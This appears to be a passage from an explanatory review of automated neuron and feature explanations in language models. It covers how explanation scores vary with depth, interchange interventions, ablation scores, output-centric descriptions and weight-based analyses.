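The random model therefore provides a baseline for comparing layers. Suppose the average score falls from 0.85 in an early layer to 0.70 in a late one in the trained model, and from 0.80 to 0.68 in the random model. The trained model's score falls by 0.15, which is only 0.03 more than the random model's. Without the random model's scores, a researcher might attribute the whole 0.15 to more complex concepts. Subtracting one fall from the other is only a rough correction, though, because similar scores can have different causes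 in the two models.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models that the explanation scores don't show. They used a simple second measure, the entropy of a feature's activation across tokens, which is zero if a feature fires on only one token and 3 bits if its activation is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rises with depth in trained models, where later features respond to a wider range of tokens, but stays low in random models, where features don't become more complex.

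Responding to many different tokens lowers a feature's score mainly when the tokens have nothing in common. In random versions of the largest model, features that fired on a wider variety of tokens had worse explanations. The link was weaker in the trained version, where some features fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. For example, one feature in layer 8 fires on words in phrases such as "Economic Development Authority", and the explainer described it as economic concepts, development and business.

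Explainers can also fail on simple features. The explanation for the "Stark" feature describes nouns for people or entities with authority over something, although the shared word fragment is obvious. An explainer that focuses on meaning can miss a spelling pattern. This is another case where the form of explanation is unsuitable. The same problem could also affect layers near the output, where some neurons again respond to word fragments.

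Autoencoder training also affects how scores change with depth. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders for the 1-billion-parameter model on either 1 million or 1 billion tokens. With 1 million, scores were only slightly lower in the earliest layers but declined sharply with depth. A fall in the scores of autoencoder features can therefore mean that the autoencoders for later layers needed more training.

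High scores could also be an artefact of using top-activating texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* tested this by recomputing the scores for each layer on random fragments alone, and concluded that the high scores were not such an artefact. The paper also warns that random fragments probably underrate sparse features, which fire less often in any given fragment.

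These controls used autoencoder features, so they don't show how much of the fall for neurons is an artefact. Neurons also receive vectors in which attention has mixed the surrounding text, but they don't depend on a second network that may be poorly trained. Running Neuron to Graph or a simulator on the neurons of a randomised model would provide the missing baseline.

### Which causes the evidence supports

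The best-supported explanation for the differences between layers is that some neurons are described in a form that doesn't suit them. This explains why scores change with depth in opposite directions in image and language models, and why token patterns work best near the input. It is also consistent with scores recovering in later layers of Llama, if neurons there respond to topics or words that a sentence can name. However, the evidence is indirect, because the comparison of token patterns and sentences doesn't separate results by layer.

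Poor examples explain a smaller part of the decline with depth. Rewriting removed about a quarter of the decline in Gemma-2-2B, and longer excerpts might remove more. There is stronger evidence that polysemantic neurons lower scores overall than that they affect how scores change with depth. The scoring method alone can make scores fall with depth in small models, but nobody appears to have measured how much of the decline it causes for neurons.

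The causes also overlap, so their shares of the fall may not add up to the total. Explaining a neuron that responds to ten unrelated phrases takes more examples, a format that allows a list, and a test large enough to include all ten. To separate the causes, researchers would have to explain the same neurons from every layer with both few and many examples, as both sentences and patterns, and repeat the test on a randomised copy of the model.

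## Does knowing what activates a neuron tell us what it does?

Only partly. An explanation can predict every firing correctly and still leave out the effect, which depends on the neuron's output weights.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on sentences about competition in business and finance. Increasing its activation makes the model write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature promotes "war" where the word fits as a metaphor, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Someone who read only the activating texts would probably label it "business competition".

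The gap between what activates a neuron and what it does may be wider near the output. A neuron in an early layer affects the next token mainly through later layers, which use what it has added. If it fires on the name "Severn" and adds the information that this is a river, the explanation "the name Severn" is incomplete but close to the effect. After the last layer, the model converts the vector directly into a score for each possible next token, so a last-layer neuron's effect is a change in those scores. An explanation of its firing still describes the text so far. The two can have little in common, as with the late GPT-2 neurons that fire on many kinds of text but all make years less likely. In 2026, He and colleagues reported that output scores for autoencoder features fall towards the end of Gemma-2-9B, which is consistent with a widening gap.

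### Swapping in a value from another prompt

Huang and colleagues tested neurons' effects directly by swapping activations between prompts, which they call an interchange intervention. If GPT-4's explanation "years" is right about a neuron's effect, replacing the neuron's activation in the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with its activation when the year is 2000 should change GPT-2 XL's answer from 2024 to 2001.

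The researchers chose six concepts that appear in 27% of GPT-4's explanations, covering about 80,000 neurons, and wrote two tasks for each. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres for numbers and naming a country's capital for locations. They used only prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, and ran 256 pairs of prompts per task. The score is the share of pairs in which the answer changes as predicted.

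In layers 1 to 24 of the 48, they replaced activations at the word itself, such as "2023". In later layers, they replaced them at the last token of the prompt, because earlier research suggested that the relevant information has moved there by then.

They swapped groups of neurons ranging from 1% of a set to all of it. They chose the groups by GPT-4's explanations and their scores, by how well the neurons' activations tracked the concept in the test prompts, or at random.

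Editing neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations changed the answer about as often as editing random neurons did. The explanations did better than random choice only for numbers, and even there they did far worse than choosing neurons by their activations.

The effects also depended on depth. In the first layer, 80% of the effect came from the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept, which is still about 1,300 neurons. In the middle and later layers, swaps changed the answer only when the researchers made them in several consecutive layers at once. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed what the model did.

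For example, suppose five consecutive layers each add one unit in favour of 2024. If we swap one layer, 2024 still has four units against one for 2001, so the answer stays the same. The answer changes only once we have swapped three layers.

### Whether GPT-4's explanations got a fair test

Knowing when neurons fire may still help predict their effects, since the ranking that worked best also relied only on firing. It picked neurons that were active on words for the concept and inactive on other words in the test prompts. GPT-4's explanations may have failed largely because they were wrong about when the neurons fire. Huang and colleagues call the result unsurprising, given the low precision and recall they had already measured.

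The test was also hard to pass for rare concepts. GPT-4's explanations mention numbers for 13% of neurons but time expressions for only 0.3%, which is about 19 neurons in an average layer of 6,400. The smallest group is 1% of a layer, or 64 neurons, so at least two thirds of a group chosen for time expressions would be neurons whose explanations don't mention time. Such a group should behave much like a random one even if all 19 explanations are right. This may be part of why only numbers stood out, but it can't explain the poor result for verbs, which 9% of explanations mention.

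The strong effect in the first layer also needs to be interpreted cautiously. Swapping first-layer neurons at "2023" probably makes every later layer process a different number, whatever the task. The effect would then show that these neurons help represent which number the text contains, but not that they help compute the next year.

### How much a failed task counts against an explanation

How far a failed task should lower our confidence in an explanation depends on how often a correct explanation would pass. Let *p* be the probability that the explanation is right before the test, and *t* the probability that a right explanation passes. If wrong explanations never pass, the probability after a failure is

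*p*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *pt*)

Suppose *p* is 0.5. If right explanations pass 80% of the time, one failure lowers the probability to 0.17. If they pass only 5% of the time, one failure lowers it to 0.49, and even ten independent failures lower it only to 0.37.

For single neurons in GPT-2 XL, *t* seems to be very low, because no single neuron changed an answer in any task. A failed swap of one neuron is therefore almost no evidence against its explanation. A failed swap of a large group is stronger evidence when another group of the same size passes, as the groups chosen by their activations did.

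A correct explanation can also fail because the task is unsuitable. Huang and colleagues point out that, of two neurons explained as "numerical values", one in the first layer might detect a number while one in the middle layers might compare two numbers. A task that requires no comparison wouldn't reveal the second neuron's role. The score counts only changed answers, so if a swap lowers the probability of "2024" from 99% to 60%, the task counts as a failure even though the neuron clearly matters.

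Steering a small group of neurons can change a model's answer if the neurons are chosen partly for their effect on the output. An undated forum post, *do we need sparsity afterall*, ranks 239,616 neurons in 26 layers by how much each neuron's activation differs between two similar prompts, multiplied by how strongly the output reacts to a small change in that activation. In this one small experiment, steering the top 100 neurons (less than 0.05% of the total) shifted the model's scores by 11.06 and reversed its prediction, while steering 100 random neurons shifted them by 0.05.

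### OpenAI's ablation score

Bills and colleagues had proposed their own test of effect in 2023, the ablation score. They run GPT-2 XL with the simulator's predictions in place of the neuron's real activations and measure how much the model's output changes. For comparison, they run it with the neuron fixed at its average activation:

ablation score = 1 − *D*(simulated) / *D*(mean)

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the normal and altered models' next-token probabilities, averaged over all positions in many texts. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

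Suppose fixing the riverside neuron at its average gives a distance of 0.010, and using activations predicted from "the word *bank*" gives 0.004. The score is 1 − 0.004/0.010, or 0.6. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction no better than the average scores 0. The score is negative if the predictions disturb the model more than the average does, which can happen when the simulator predicts strong activations where there are none.

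The ablation score takes a lot of computation, because the model has to process the texts again for every neuron and every explanation. Bills and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the simulation score. Atkinson and Feucht report that the group found it a reasonable proxy for the ablation score.

This agreement is only weak evidence that the explanations capture what neurons do, because both scores test the same predicted activations. The ablation score differs only in giving more weight to errors that affect the output. The explanation "fires on full stops" doesn't describe the neuron's effect, but it could get a perfect ablation score if the neuron fires equally on all full stops and on nothing else. It would get the same score whether the neuron makes a capital letter more likely or helps count sentences.

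This also explains how OpenAI's result can be compatible with the interventions by Huang and colleagues. They tested whether a neuron controls the model's use of the concept in the neuron's explanation, and a neuron can fire predictably without controlling that use.

### Explaining a neuron by what it promotes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead explain neurons by their effect on the model's output. Their simplest method, VocabProj, multiplies a neuron's output weights by the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into scores for the next token. This ranks tokens by how much more or less likely the neuron would make them if it acted directly on the output. GPT-4o-mini then summarises the 50 tokens at each end of the ranking. A second method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 short random texts while holding the neuron at a high activation, and finds the tokens whose scores change most.

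The researchers compared these explanations with ordinary ones, written from top-activating texts, in two tests:

- In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The explanation passes if the first five produce a higher average activation.
- In the output test, the model continues prompts such as "I think" while the researchers hold the unit at a high activation. They repeat this with two other units chosen at random. GPT-4o-mini reads the explanation and has to pick the matching set of texts out of the three, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

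The tests covered autoencoder features in three models and 80 neurons from each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ordinary explanations generally did better than output-based ones in the input test and worse in the output test, often by a wide margin. Transluce's explanations of the Llama neurons, each the best of many candidates, did better than all others in the input test but still worse than output-based explanations in the output test. Selecting more strictly for explanations that match when a neuron fires evidently didn't produce a good account of its effect on the output.

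Explanations based on both what activates a neuron and how it affects the model's output did best overall. In Gemma-2-2B, they beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points in each test.

VocabProj did worst on the output test in early layers and gradually improved with depth, which is roughly the reverse of the pattern Neuron to Graph showed for firing. VocabProj treats every neuron as if it were in the last layer. This is most misleading for early neurons, because later layers still transform what those neurons add.

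Units in the feed-forward blocks were harder to steer than features of the vectors that pass between layers. The best results in the output test were about 45% to 50% for the feed-forward units and 66% for the features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each feed-forward block changes the vector only gradually, so a single unit in it has little influence. They also warn that the output test is fairly noisy.

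They compared the two kinds of explanation by reading both for 100 Gemma features whose explanations had passed both tests. In 41 cases the two were similar. In 23, the output-based explanation was a more general version of the activation-based one, and in another 23 the two described different but compatible aspects of the feature. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. One feature in layer 19 of 26 activates on references to political events and milestones, but it promotes tokens about days, weeks and months. An explanation can therefore pass the test for what activates a feature without describing the feature's effect.

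The two kinds of test can even rank features in opposite orders. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that Paulo and colleagues found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and one intervention-based score. Depth could produce this pattern if early features fire on recognisable words but barely affect the next token, while late features promote recognisable words but fire on miscellaneous text. Early features would then score well on input-based tests and badly on intervention-based ones, and late features would do the reverse.

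### What neurons read and what they write

Whether firing is a good guide to effect can also be checked in the weights alone, without running any text. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, did this for 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Neurons in these models have two lists of input weights, **k** and a gate **g**:

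activation = Swish(**x** · **g**) × (**x** · **k**)

Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. The gate largely controls whether the neuron is active, and **k** controls the strength and the sign.

Gerstner and Schütze compared the direction of the output weights **v** with those of the input weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If **v** is similar to **k**, the neuron adds more of what it detected, which they call enrichment. If **v** points the opposite way, the neuron removes what it detected, which they call depletion. Often the gate detects something else, which makes the effect conditional. For example, such a neuron might strengthen the prediction "review" only where the next word should be a verb.

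In all 12 models, the median similarity between **k** and **v** is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, 25% of neurons have output weights close to one of the directions they read, using a cut-off of 0.5, and the share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. Across the whole model, over 80% of these neurons perform conditional enrichment. Depletion neurons appear mainly in the last few layers.

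For many neurons in the early-middle layers, an accurate explanation of what activates them is a fair first guess about what they add. Near the output, this guess more often has the wrong sign, because a neuron that detects a likely next word may make that word less likely.

Even in the early-middle layers, we can only guess what a neuron does from what activates it. When the cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the direction it reads is 0.5, only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along that direction. The rest points elsewhere, perhaps to a related concept. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that a neuron might detect "Ireland" and add "Dublin". By their cut-off, three quarters of Llama's neurons have output weights that aren't close to either input direction.

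They also examined individual neurons near the end of OLMo-7B, a 32-layer model. The table shows five of them.

| Layer | Where the neuron is strongly active | Effect on the next token |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | the line break after the description of an e-book | promotes "review" |
| 28 | "Oh", where "Oh, well" would make sense | promotes "well" |
| 29 | "here or" | promotes "there" |
| 30 | "at", where "at once" would fit | promotes "when" |
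| 31 | punctuation, often before "meanwhile" or "instead" | suppresses "again" |

A person who knew only the middle column might guess the effect in the second and third rows, but not the one in the last. That last neuron doesn't have a consistent effect. After "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, it is weakly active with the opposite sign and makes "again" more likely. The researchers chose neurons with especially clear effects on a few tokens, so these examples aren't typical.

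Older models seem to follow a different pattern. In GPT-2, what Gerstner and Schütze call depletion neurons appear mostly in earlier layers, and some early token detectors in OPT suppress the tokens they detect. An explanation such as "the word *title*" could accurately describe when such a neuron fires, but the neuron would remove information about that word. The difference matters because the interventions and the ablation score both come from GPT-2 XL.

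Comparing weights also has limits, because two directions can be mathematically unrelated and still represent much the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze suspect that enrichment helps the model recall facts and that depletion removes information that is no longer useful, but they haven't yet tested this by switching neurons off.

### Combining weights with activations

Golimblevskaia and colleagues use weights to write explanations. They explain transcoder features, whose input and output weights make it easy to trace connections between layers.

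The WeightLens method finds the tokens whose vectors best match a feature's input weights and adds tokens that activate strongly connected features in earlier layers. It then runs the model and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature on their own. It doesn't need a large collection of texts or an explainer. For features that respond to particular tokens, its explanations are as good as or better than those written from top-activating texts.

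Such features are a minority in newer models. WeightLens produced a confirmed explanation for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, but only 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share dropped in the middle layers and only partly recovered in later ones. Some of the late features in Gemma link a word to its usual continuation, such as "apologize" to "for", so a short explanation can cover both what activates the feature and what it does.

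For features that depend on context, a method called CircuitLens traces which earlier tokens contributed to an activation through attention. It also has the model generate 15 more tokens and checks which of them the feature helped produce. One feature in layer 21 of Gemma's 26 activates on "on" and on certain verbs. It helps the model produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on", which explains why it activates on tokens that look miscellaneous without the output.

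Tracing the output this way takes much more computation, since each new token requires a forward and a backward pass through the model. It is also least informative near the input. Early features rarely contributed directly to the model's text, and when they did, the contribution usually stopped after one token. Later features contributed more often, sometimes to phrases of several tokens.

FADE's faithfulness score measures whether changing a feature moves the output towards the concept in its explanation. Even with all this information added, scores were low for every method and rose only in the later layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low scores to redundancy, since other parts of the model can compensate for a change to one feature. They propose changing groups of features or whole circuits instead.
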